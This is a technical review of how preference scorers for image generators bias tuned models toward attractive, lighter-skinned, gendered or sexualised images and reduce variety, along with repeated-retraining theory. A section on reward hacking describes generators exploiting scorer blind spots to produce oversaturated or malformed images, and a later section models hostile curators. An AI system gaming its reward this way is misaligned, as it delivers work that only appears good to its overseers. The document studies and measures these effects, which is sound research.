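One set of prompts asked for full-body photographs of men and women doing ordinary things, such as holding a book. A separate classifier labelled each image as neutral or as sexual to a low, medium or high degree, and the team counted all the sexual labels as not safe for work. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of such images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, averaged over three generators. The paper prints these figures with a percent sign, but they are average changes in a yes-or-no label. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

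The second experiment started from noise that produced, for example, a Black woman when the prompt asked only for a doctor. After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, the team's classifier labelled more than 80% of the Black subjects as White. Across all non-White subjects, it labelled 89.2% as White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Subjects who started as White almost always stayed White.

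Part of this drift may come from the generators. They seldom drew such doctors unprompted, so the team used 400 optimisation steps to find noise that produced them. Moving away from that noise in almost any direction might bring back the generator's usual doctor. The scores still seem to matter, since the drift was much weaker with CLIP, and non-White subjects mostly kept their apparent race when the team minimised the scores instead of maximising them. The labels also depend on CLIP, which the team used to compare each image with average portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender.

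### Attractive faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) examines whether the bias towards attractive faces comes from the people who supply the preferences. In the study, 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated the faces for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

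The main test used only the two photographs in each set, whose image quality should hardly differ. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. This held under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics), and the effect was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

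Attractiveness could also outweigh realism. In a simulated leaderboard that matched less attractive photographs against more attractive generated faces, the generated faces led by 124 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons. When the photographs were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, though the gap in attractiveness was also smaller.

Mannering and colleagues tested whether scorers had learned the same habit by editing 100 celebrity faces along 40 labelled attributes, such as "attractive", "young" and "wearing a hat", and correlating the strength of each edit with the score. The table compares the correlations for "attractive" with what each scorer's annotators judged.

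| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | What its annotators judged |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | aesthetic appeal, prompt match and image quality |
| PickScore | 0.64 | personal preference |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | aesthetic appeal, prompt match and image quality |
| MPS | 0.49 | aesthetics, detail, prompt match and overall quality |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness |

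For the first four, no attribute had a stronger correlation than attractiveness. For ImageReward, three attributes did, and the correlation with attractiveness disappeared when each image had a detailed caption. ImageReward's instructions put the least weight on taste, and its annotators had to describe and rate each image before ranking, which may have slowed them down and drawn their attention to quality. The effect of wording in the 47-person study supports this explanation. But ImageReward also differs in its base network and its data, and nobody has trained two otherwise identical scorers on differently worded questions.

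The editing tool may have changed more than attractiveness, so the team also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data includes real images. The photographs were supposed to differ little in quality. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's ratings of facial beauty, so those ratings accounted for about an eighth of the variation in scores.

### What tuning on these scores does to faces

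Mannering and colleagues then tuned two generators by back-propagating a reward, using HPSv2.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore for a small generator of celebrity faces. A separate network, trained on human ratings, estimated the attractiveness of 5,000 faces after each of three passes through the data. The average rose for both generators and the spread narrowed, partly because many faces had reached the top of the scale. The faces also became younger and more often female, and PickScore's gradient often turned non-White faces into White ones. The tuned images also had fewer visible defects, so the higher attractiveness scores might partly reflect cleaner skin and better-drawn eyes.

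A test with ReNO shows more directly how optimising for a reward model can conflict with the prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α initially produced faces with an estimated attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty steps of optimisation with HPSv2.1 raised this to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score is supposed to include prompt match, but it rose as the picture stopped matching the prompt. In filtered fine-tuning, such a picture would enter the training set with the caption "unattractive face".

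Whether images drift toward men or women depends on the scorer and the prompt. In the face portraits, HPSv2.1 changed 61 subjects from male to female and 3 from female to male. In Abdel Magid's pictures of people at work, ImageReward changed more than 39% of the women to men.

Released generators show a similar lean towards attractive faces. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, gave 27 of them prompts that never mention looks, and 550 people rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, the faces scored 0.34 to 2.06 points higher than photographs of real people. Automated measures also scored faces from prompts for White people higher than faces from prompts for Black people, and the gap was about two to six times as large as in photographs. Preference tuning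 is one possible cause, but the generators also differ in their training data, filtering and design, and Alvero and colleagues could not separate the effects of these factors.

### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

If the bias is known, a developer can try to remove it before filtering. Mannering and colleagues estimate the attractiveness $A$ of each face and adjust its score $S$ to

$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

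They choose the two numbers by minimising

$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2+\lambda\,I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other.

The team fitted the correction on 1,000 faces from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all five generators, the average correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.06 for HPSv3 and by similar amounts for PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS. The largest remaining correlation was 0.11.

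These correlations allow a rough estimate of how much filtering by score favours attractiveness. If scores and attractiveness are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the highest-scoring of four candidates is on average $1.03\rho$ standard deviations more attractive than a typical one. That is about a third of a standard deviation for a correlation of 0.33, and less than a tenth for 0.09. The estimate is loose because the measured correlations pool many prompts, while a filter usually compares candidates for the same prompt.

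The correction needs a second network to judge attractiveness, and that network reflects its own annotators' tastes. The correction also applies when a user has asked for an attractive face, so a developer would have to switch it off for such prompts. Mannering and colleagues did not train a generator on the corrected scores or test whether they predict people's choices as well as the original scores do.

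### Did the raters ask for beauty?

One defence of these scorers is that they work as intended. Kirstain's team told people to click the image they personally preferred, and if people prefer attractive faces and clean, bright pictures, a good model of preference has to reflect that. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), who are among the scorers' sharpest critics, accept this much. They argue that a general preference can be a reasonable default but should not override what a user explicitly requests.

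One audit used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that they asked for things people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Each scorer then rated two images against the rewritten caption, one generated from the original and one from the rewrite. Another model, whose judgements agreed well with people's, decided which image matched the rewritten caption better. HPSv3 gave that image the higher score only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for HPSv2.1 and 85% for PickScore. CLIP, which has no preference training, did so 91% of the time, so the prompts were not too hard to understand. HPSv3 also did worst with negative emotions. When the prompt asked for an angry face, it gave a higher score to a happy version of the same person 81% of the time.

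HPSv3's training data may explain some of this. Its developers kept only pairs on which annotators agreed almost completely, which would remove most images that some people love and others dislike. PickScore's better result shows that a reward model can learn from preferences without losing this much prompt match.

The reply is also weaker for attractiveness than it first seems. Participants in the 47-person study favoured attractive faces even when told to judge only image quality, so a scorer trained on their answers would mismeasure quality. These audits also describe no instruction telling annotators to favour White doctors. Favouring attractive faces may harm other people too. In a 570-person experiment by Alvero and colleagues, participants who had seen especially attractive AI-generated faces later rated real job candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable.

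### From gradients to selection

None of the optimisation tests used a filter. ReNO and the two tuning runs follow the reward's gradient, changing images step by step to raise their scores, and many such steps can lead to images that the generator would almost never produce by chance. A filter can only choose among the candidates it has. If 2% of a generator's images of women are sexual, keeping the best of four can raise that share to at most 7.8% in one ideal round, even if the sexual images always score highest. The 19-point rise with PickScore is therefore a poor guide to what a filter would do.

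Selection has no such limit when it makes something rarer. Suppose that one in five images for "a doctor" shows a Black person. If the scorer always ranked those images last, such an image would win only when all four candidates showed a Black person, which happens 0.16% of the time. If the scorer instead rated those images 0.2 standard deviations lower on average, their share would fall from 20% to about 17%.

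The nearest direct evidence comes from the skin-tone audit, which also picked the highest-scoring of four images and measured skin tone in the winners. On real faces, PickScore shifted the average 3.2 degrees towards darker skin and HPSv2 shifted it 4.3 degrees towards lighter skin, on a scale where each of six standard skin types spans about 26 degrees. The LAION predictor caused no significant shift. On SDXL's faces, the LAION predictor shifted the average 26.1 degrees towards darker skin, and HPSv2 shifted it 14.3 degrees in the same direction.

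*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* treats the large shifts as an artefact of how SDXL renders different skin tones, and relies on the results from photographs instead. This is sensible for judging the scorer, but filtered fine-tuning selects from generated images, so a developer who filters SDXL's output would also get the artefact. The shift would probably be smaller than 26 degrees, because the audit's prompts covered all six skin types equally and the candidates for an ordinary prompt vary less in skin tone.

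## Experiments on bias and diversity in the tuned generator

An audit can show that a scorer rates pictures of men above pictures of women, but finding out whether the tuned generator then draws more men requires a training experiment. *From Preferences to Prejudice*, by Zefan Cai, Haoyi Qiu and colleagues, is the most complete experiment of this kind. It tracks gender and ethnicity from the human choices in preference datasets, through the reward models trained on them, to the people shown in a video generator's clips after tuning.

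### 42 verbs, seven groups and three judges

The prompts describe a person doing something, such as baking cookies in a kitchen. They cover 42 verbs, including cook, fish, pray, row and sweep, that earlier research had linked to stereotypes. One set of prompts says only "person". The other set, of 294 prompts, adds one of seven ethnic groups (White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Middle Eastern) but doesn't specify gender. Cai's team generated ten clips for each.

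Three open vision-language models labelled the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of every clip, and the final label was decided by vote. On a sample of 400 clips, these labels matched the majority of three human annotators 99% of the time for gender and 83% for ethnicity.

The gender favored in the human choices differed between datasets. In HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, annotators tended to choose the image of a man for 18 of the 26 verbs with enough data. In Pick-a-Pic, users tended to choose the image of a woman for 11 of 18. Coin flips would give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time, so the Pick-a-Pic result is weak evidence of a preference.

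To test the scorers, the team used the image generator FLUX to make pictures of men and women doing the same things, then scored them against prompts that named the ethnic group but not the gender. HPSv2.0 rated the men 0.60 standard deviations higher. HPSv2.1 and PickScore rated the women about 0.1 standard deviations higher, which was not significantly different from the gap for CLIP, the network both are built on.

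The team then used each scorer to tune a fast version of the open video generator VideoCrafter-2. They back-propagated the reward for 200 steps, combining this with ordinary training on real clips from the WebVid-10M dataset. The table shows the share of men in the clips, averaged over the seven groups. The last two rows are for scorers the team built to favour one gender.

| Reward used for tuning | Scorer's lean, in standard deviations | Men in the clips | Men for each woman |
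|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 90% | 9.2 |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 towards men | 96% | 22 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 towards women | 61% | 1.6 |
| PickScore | 0.12 towards women | 69% | 2.2 |
| built to favour men | 1.53 towards men | 98% | 47 |
| built to favour women | 0.74 towards women | 65% | 1.9 |

The share of men always moved in the direction of the scorer's lean, but a larger lean didn't reliably produce a larger change. HPSv2.1 lowered the share of men by 29 points, slightly more than a scorer whose lean towards women was over seven times as large. HPSv2.1 may have favoured some other feature that goes with women in this generator's clips. The real WebVid clips may also have contributed, because those that match these verbs show slightly more women than men. But HPSv2.0 raised the share of men when used with the same real clips, so the scorer clearly matters. The study doesn't include a run without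 a reward, which would have separated the two effects.

T2V-Turbo-V1, a released video model that its developers tuned with HPSv2.1 and two video scorers, showed men in 92% of clips, compared with 88% for its base model. Tuning with HPSv2.1 alone had instead lowered the share of men. In InstructVideo, another released model, tuning with HPSv2.0 was followed by a rise from 74% to 76%, which could be chance.

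Tuning changed the ethnic balance very little, although it changed the gender balance a great deal. Cai and colleagues report that tuning with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1 reduced the overrepresentation of White people, but their score depends on how many ethnic groups appear in the clips. It takes the White share and subtracts the share each group would have if all the groups that appear were equally common, which is 25 points for four groups and 50 for two. Fewer groups appeared after tuning, so more was subtracted. Adding those points back gives a White share of 89% before tuning and 87%, 93% and 88% after tuning with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, respectively. The study's separate index of ethnic diversity did not change significantly either.

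### Preference data that always favours one gender

For the last two rows of the table, Cai's team paired every FLUX picture of a man with every picture of a woman for the same verb and ethnic group, which gave 2.94 million pairs. They made two datasets from these pairs, labeling the picture of the man as better in every pair of one and the picture of the woman as better in every pair of the other. They added the same 537,660 pairs without faces to both datasets, then trained one scorer on each.

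The comparison between the two scorers is the strongest causal evidence in the study, because both were trained on the same images and only the labels differed. The labels must therefore account for the gap between 98% and 65% men. Each scorer changed the ratio of men to women by a factor of about five, in opposite directions.

Neither dataset is balanced, and neither produced balanced clips. Cai and colleagues suggest that the right mixture of the two could make the shares nearly equal, but they didn't test one. They also chose not to train a neutral scorer because they thought it would reinforce the base model's skew towards men. Under the formulas for ideal selection, however, a score unrelated to gender would keep the share of men at 90% rather than raise it.

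### How far the result carries over to filtering

None of these runs used a filter, but a rough calculation can estimate the effect of one. If the scores are normally distributed and the biases measured on FLUX pictures also hold for the generator's own clips, keeping the best of four candidates with HPSv2.0 would raise the share of men from 90% to about 95%, close to the 96% that Cai's team measured. Using HPSv2.1 instead would lower the share to about 89%, still far above 61%.

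No scorer could reach 61% in one ideal round of picking the best of four candidates. Even if a clip of a woman always won when one was available, all four candidates would show men about 66% of the time. Training with a gradient does not have this limit. The effect should therefore carry over to filtering in direction but not in size.

### What anyone has measured after filtering

Only a handful of experiments measured variety after training on selected images, and no published experiment seems to have compared the gender or ethnic makeup of generated images before and after filtered fine-tuning. In the BAGEL experiments, variety fell about as much in the control run, which did not use the scores, as in the filtered run. Anil and colleagues reported a worse FID only for page layouts.

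*DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple text-to-image model whose supervised stage used only 1,033 images. The developers filtered the pretraining data with the LAION aesthetic predictor and an internal model, and people then chose images from the remainder to cover a range of objects and styles. The final stage trained the model by back-propagating gradients from the HPSv2 score.

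| Stage | FID (lower is better) | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| after pretraining | 13.0 | 74.2 | 5.62 |
| after training on the selected images | 22.5 | 79.0 | 5.89 |
| after reward tuning | 32.2 | 82.9 | 6.21 |

This stage used real images, so it was not filtered fine-tuning in the strict sense, but it did combine selection by score with ordinary supervised training. FID rose almost as much as in the reward stage. The developers attribute this to a shift in the kind of image. Hand-picked attractive pictures would indeed move the model away from ordinary photographs even if it lost no variety, but FID cannot distinguish such a shift from a loss of variety.

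Reward weighting, the method most similar to filtering, has produced a clearer collapse in diversity. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, a 2025 paper, trained Stable Diffusion 3 on the single prompt "a cat in the sky", repeatedly weighting the model's newest images by their CLIP scores. The images lost their variety unless the training objective penalized moving away from the base model. This was a severe test because the model was updated many times on only one prompt.

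Training on generated images without any selection has less consistent effects. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) replaced more and more of the real images in two datasets with generated ones, then trained CLIP and captioning models on the results. Only some measures of bias rose. Those models don't generate images, so the experiment is only loosely comparable to fine-tuning an image generator.

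### Variety lost to reward tuning

In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) measured how much images generated from the same prompt varied. They generated five images for each of 400 prompts, passed them through DINO, a vision network, and averaged the distances between the resulting vectors. As they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 by back-propagating the HPSv2.1 score, the score of its images rose and the average distance fell. Faces started to look alike, and the same spots of light appeared in the backgrounds.

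The team recovered much of the variety by using the original network for the early denoising steps and the tuned one for the rest. Their full method, also called ImageReFL, trains the network to improve real images to which the program has added noise, so that it needs fewer steps to make a difference. These are the results for SDXL, tuned with HPSv2.1:

| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | ImageReward (held out) | Variety within a prompt | FID |
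|---|---|---|---|---|
| tuned network for all 40 steps | 39.3 | 1.48 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| tuned network for the last 20 steps | 37.0 | 1.45 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
| ImageReFL network for the last 5 steps | 37.0 | 1.52 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

Switching networks halfway increased variety by about 50% and hardly changed the held-out score. Some of the gain may come from guidance, which the team used only with the original network. In a study, 20 participants judged ImageReFL's images more diverse than those of the fully tuned network in 69% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the generator and reward.

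This is the reverse of P-GRAFT, which tunes the early steps. Tuning those steps helps when the reward depends on the number and position of objects, but leaving them untuned keeps the compositions varied, so a developer who wants both benefits may have to compromise.

Reinforcement learning causes similar losses of diversity. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models converged on similar faces, styles, layouts and tones. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes the loss of diversity to scoring each image alone, which leaves no way to penalize near-copies. Filters usually score images alone too, but the cap on how common any image can become in one round limits the damage.

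*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the images for each update of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore as the reward. Using images with similar rewards preserved 9% to 31% more variety at the same reward level than using images with widely different rewards.

### Artefacts that the scorers miss

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the autoregressive image model Janus-Pro with four rewards: HPS; Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects in the prompt; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

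Different rewards produced different faults. The table also gives GPT-4o's realism ratings, from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. The last column shows the effect of adding ArtifactReward, the team's own scorer.

| Training reward | Typical change in the images | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | vivid, oversaturated colours; objects less accurate | 0.475 | 0.661 |
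| Grounding DINO | simple scenes centred on the objects | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | simple scenes centred on the objects | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | still oversaturated | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Structural faults appeared under all four, including bent tennis rackets, extra limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues used 202 pairs of images to trace these faults to the scorers. Each pair had one clean image and one that people had marked as flawed. HPS gave the clean image the higher score 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ImageReward did so 68% of the time, counting ties as half. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in about 70% of the pairs. The LAION aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in 118 of the 202 pairs.

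This test is more relevant to filtering than the training runs are, because a filter only ranks images. Filtering with HPS would probably leave such faults about as common, and filtering with the aesthetic predictor might make them slightly more common.

ArtifactReward scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains artefacts. A program refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward picked the clean image in 80% of the pairs, though the test favoured it because the question had been tuned on the same kind of image. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every run but somewhat worsened colour and appeal. With HPS, for instance, GPT-4o's aesthetic rating of the larger model fell from 0.653 to 0.582.

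The rewards' effect on realism also depended on the base model's quality. In the 1-billion-parameter version, which started at a realism of only 0.355, all four flawed rewards raised realism even without ArtifactReward. In the larger version, HPS and Grounding DINO each lowered realism when used alone.

Apple's *DiT-Air* team met the same problem, though it wasn't studying reward hacking. In the reward stage, the team trained on the 2,000 prompts with the lowest scores and found that HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images. They stopped training early and report that the finished model had fewer structural artefacts and matched its prompts better. They don't say how they decided when to stop.

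### Safeguards in the choice of training images

Combining scorers helps only if they miss different things. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS made training steadier, but the colours stayed oversaturated and the structural faults remained. Most of the scorers that Hong and colleagues tested were close to chance at spotting those faults, so an image of a hand with six fingers could easily pass several of them. ArtifactReward helped because it targeted faults that other scorers were known to miss. Summing HPSv2.0 and PickScore might partly cancel their opposite gender biases, but nobody seems to have trained a generator on the sum. Mannering and colleagues' correction for attractiveness is also untested in training.

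De-duplication has even less evidence to support it, since Anil and colleagues applied their rule to molecules, not images. A developer could discard images whose DINO vectors are nearly identical, but this doesn't help if they keep only one image per prompt, and it can't detect that the images for thousands of different prompts have all acquired the same warm lighting.

Quotas let the developer control the shares of men and women directly, by ranking the two groups separately and keeping a set number of each. This guarantees the balance of the training set if the labels are right, but it needs enough candidates. If nine in ten candidates show men, a set of four will include no woman about two-thirds of the time, and it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of at least one. Labels are less reliable for ethnicity, where even a panel of three models disagreed with people on a sixth of the clips.

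No experiment seems to have combined quotas with a reward filter. The closest evidence comes from methods that steer the output towards target shares. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) lowered the share of men from 90% to 65% in one example and the share of women from 67% to 51% in another. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) compares groups of images, so a group's balance can count as well as the quality of each image. Somebody still has to choose the target, and Cai and colleagues argue that the affected communities should be involved in that choice.

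### Safeguards during and after training

Of these measures, mixing in real images has the best support, at least for how the pictures look. In the early experiment by Lee's team, it lowered the FID without reducing the reward. But Cai's runs also used real clips throughout training, and the share of men still changed by up to 29 percentage points. Real images have their own skews. White people were heavily overrepresented among the WebVid clips with these verbs.

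Stopping early can avoid the worst artefacts. In Hong's experiment, the scores of the HPS run collapsed soon after step 1,200, so any earlier stop would have been better than none. But Cai's gender shifts took only 200 steps, and a developer who waited for visible artefacts could miss such a change entirely. In *ImageReFL*, variety fell as the reward rose, so there was no obvious point to stop. Penalising distance from the base model involves the same compromise. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong penalty keeps diversity but slows the gain in reward, while a weak one risks collapse. In supervised training on a small selected set, the number of passes plays a similar role. The *DiT-Air* team trained for 2,500 steps with 64 images each, or about 155 passes through 1,033 images.

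Held-out rewards can reveal a problem but not prevent it, and a badly chosen one hides it. During Hong's HPS run, the LAION aesthetic score rose along with the training reward. Both scorers are built on CLIP, so a developer who relied on the aesthetic score would have seen steady progress. PickScore and VQAScore did not rise consistently, which was a better warning. In *DiT-Air*, PickScore, CLIPScore and GenEval all improved through both stages while the FID more than doubled.

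A human rater who compares two single images cannot notice that the tuned generator produces the same face every time. Sorokin's team showed participants whole rows of images and asked which row was more diverse, and the difference was plain. Raters are less useful for detecting a bias they share, such as the one towards attractive faces. To measure changes in gender or ethnicity, developers have to count images. They would need about 700 from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 90% to 85% men.

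## Theory and simulation of repeated training rounds

A shift of a few percentage points is easy to miss after one round of filtering. If the shifted model generates the next round's candidates and the same scorer filters them, the shift grows. Most evidence on long retraining loops comes from theorems about idealised models and experiments on very small images.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) give the standard analysis in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had in mind services such as Midjourney, which shows a user four images for each prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images end up in public datasets such as JourneyDB. Later generators may train on those datasets, so the loop can run without any developer planning it.

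### The loop as a formula

In round $t$ the current model $p_t$ draws $K$ candidates, and somebody keeps one of them. The choice is partly random. Candidate $x_k$ wins with probability

$$P(x_k\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. For two candidates this is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. The next model trains only on the winners, and the analysis assumes that it matches their distribution perfectly. Ferbach and colleagues show that

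$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H(x),\qquad H(x)=K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(y_j)-r(x)}}\right]$$

where the average runs over the rival candidates $y_j$. The factor $H$ is always below $K$, so no image can become more than $K$ times as common in one round. With a very large number of candidates, the sum over the rivals settles at its average, and the update simplifies to

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

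Each round multiplies an image's probability by $e^{r}$, up to a constant. The result after $t$ rounds is exactly the distribution $Q^*$ that solves the KL-regularised problem with $\alpha=1/t$. Even with the same settings in every round, the implied penalty for leaving the base model is therefore a tenth as large after ten rounds as after one.

### A small bias over ten rounds

Suppose that the base model draws two kinds of image equally often, and that the scorer gives one kind 0.2 points more for no good reason. The favoured kind would win only 55% of direct comparisons. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2}=1.22$. After ten rounds the odds are $e^{2}$, or 7.4 to 1, and the favoured kind makes up 88% of the images.

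Smaller sets of candidates slow the drift:

| Candidates for each choice | Favoured kind after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 73% |
| 4 | 54% | 82% |
| very many | 55% | 88% |

A developer who checked only after the first round would need thousands of images to be sure that anything had changed.

### Where the loop ends

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the scores still vary:

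$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward among the images that the first model could produce. With many candidates, the covariance formula for a single round shows that the average of $e^{r}$ rises by exactly $\operatorname{Var}[e^{r}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]$. Since this average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, the gains must shrink to zero, which requires the variance to go to zero too. In the end, every image has the maximum reward $r_*$.

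By the main theorem, if the first model has some chance of producing an image with the top score, the loop converges to that model's distribution over its top-scoring images. Images with equal scores keep their relative frequencies throughout. A pass-or-fail scorer would therefore preserve all the variety among the images that pass. With a finely graded scorer, however, a single image might have the top score, and the loop would then keep narrowing towards it.

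The theorem also implies that a loop can make the first model's best images common but cannot produce anything that the first model never could.

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), Zhao, Fu and Pham extend the analysis to raters with varying, noisy preferences. They note that their results also hold for text-to-image models when each prompt is treated separately. It is still unknown whether some of these convergence results hold when the noise changes from round to round.

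### Mixing in reference data

The usual remedy is to add reference data to every training set, either real images or outputs of the original model. If a share $s$ of the training set consists of selected images, then

$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+s\,p_t(x)\,H(x)$$

One guarantee follows at once. Every kind of image keeps at least $1-s$ of its frequency in the reference data, so nothing dies out completely. Ferbach and colleagues add that the average of $e^r$ stays above its level in the reference data. They also bound the total drift, on the condition that $s$ is less than $1/K$. In terms of $s$, their bound reads

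$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\le\log\frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

With four candidates for each choice and selected images making up 20% of the training set, the drift stays below $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, however many rounds the loop runs. The theorem holds only if selected images are a small share of the training set, no more than about 6% with 16 candidates for each choice. A loop with a larger share may still be stable, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

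Reference data limits a bias without removing it. In the two-group example with many candidates, the loop settles at these levels:

| Reference data in each training set | Final share of the favoured kind |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 51% |

The same dilution applies to improvements that the developer wants, because the formula is the same whether or not a lead is deserved. The reference data also has its own biases. If it consists of outputs from a base model that shows men in nine clips out of ten, it pulls every later version back towards that ratio.

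### Airplanes and confident classifiers

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with a small flow model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images with the model and selected 2,500. A separate image classifier supplied the reward.

When the reward was the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, airplanes took over the output within ten rounds, as the theory predicts. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top answer. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares, roughly equal at the start, grew further apart with each round. The second run is closer to training on an aesthetic or preference scorer, which is also not designed to favour a particular subject.

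FID worsened sharply in both runs, but precision, a measure of how many generated images look like real ones, improved. The individual images apparently stayed realistic, and the team attributes most of the worsening in FID to the uneven mix of classes. In a third run with the confidence reward, two thirds of each training set were real images. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

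### When some of the choices are hostile

The loop optimises whatever preference the choices reflect, so its outcome depends on who chooses. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose that a share $\phi$ of the choosers are malicious, perhaps because a competitor has hired them, and follow a different reward $\tilde r$. They keep the assumptions of a perfect fit and bounded rewards. With many candidates, their update formula implies that the genuine users' average changes in one round by

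$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

If the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's outputs, both terms raise the genuine users' average reward. If the correlation is negative, the terms have opposite effects, and that average falls once the second term outweighs the first. In the two-group example, suppose a fifth of the choosers prefer the other group by the same 0.2 points. The favoured group's share still grows, but it reaches about 76% after ten rounds instead of 88%.

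The formula also covers a filter that correctly applies a flawed scorer. Set $\phi=1$, let $\tilde r$ be the scorer and let $r$ be true quality. Quality then improves only while it correlates positively with the score among the current model's outputs. This condition may be easy to meet in early rounds, when the filter removes plainly bad images. Among the images that remain, more of the variation in score may come from the scorer's errors, and the correlation can disappear or turn negative.

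In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the simulated users scored the classes in a fixed order, from 10 points for an airplane to 1 for a truck. Each round kept 25,000 of 50,000 images. When no preference labels were flipped, the share of airplanes grew steadily. Flipping a random 20% of the labels gave erratic results, though the favourite classes stayed reasonably common. Flipping a targeted 20% drove the model towards the classes users liked least.

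After only one round, the average score was 6.36 points with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the targeted attack. A model that drew all ten classes equally often would average 5.5, so the attack cancelled nearly all the benefit of selection.

Adding real images moved the output towards the equal class shares of the real data instead of restoring the users' preferences. Wei and Zhang also derive a lower limit on the reward for this mixed case. When the correlation is negative, the limit is below the starting level, so it no longer guarantees that the reward will not fall. It does not prove that the reward falls either, so the experiment is the stronger evidence here.

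### Preferences that shift with exposure

People's tastes may also adapt to the pictures they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe each image by a vector of features $\varphi(x)$ of length 1 and users' tastes by a vector $w$. The reward is $\langle w,\varphi(x)\rangle$, which is highest when the image points in the direction of current taste. After each round, tastes move a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the new model's average image:

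$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[\varphi(x)]$$

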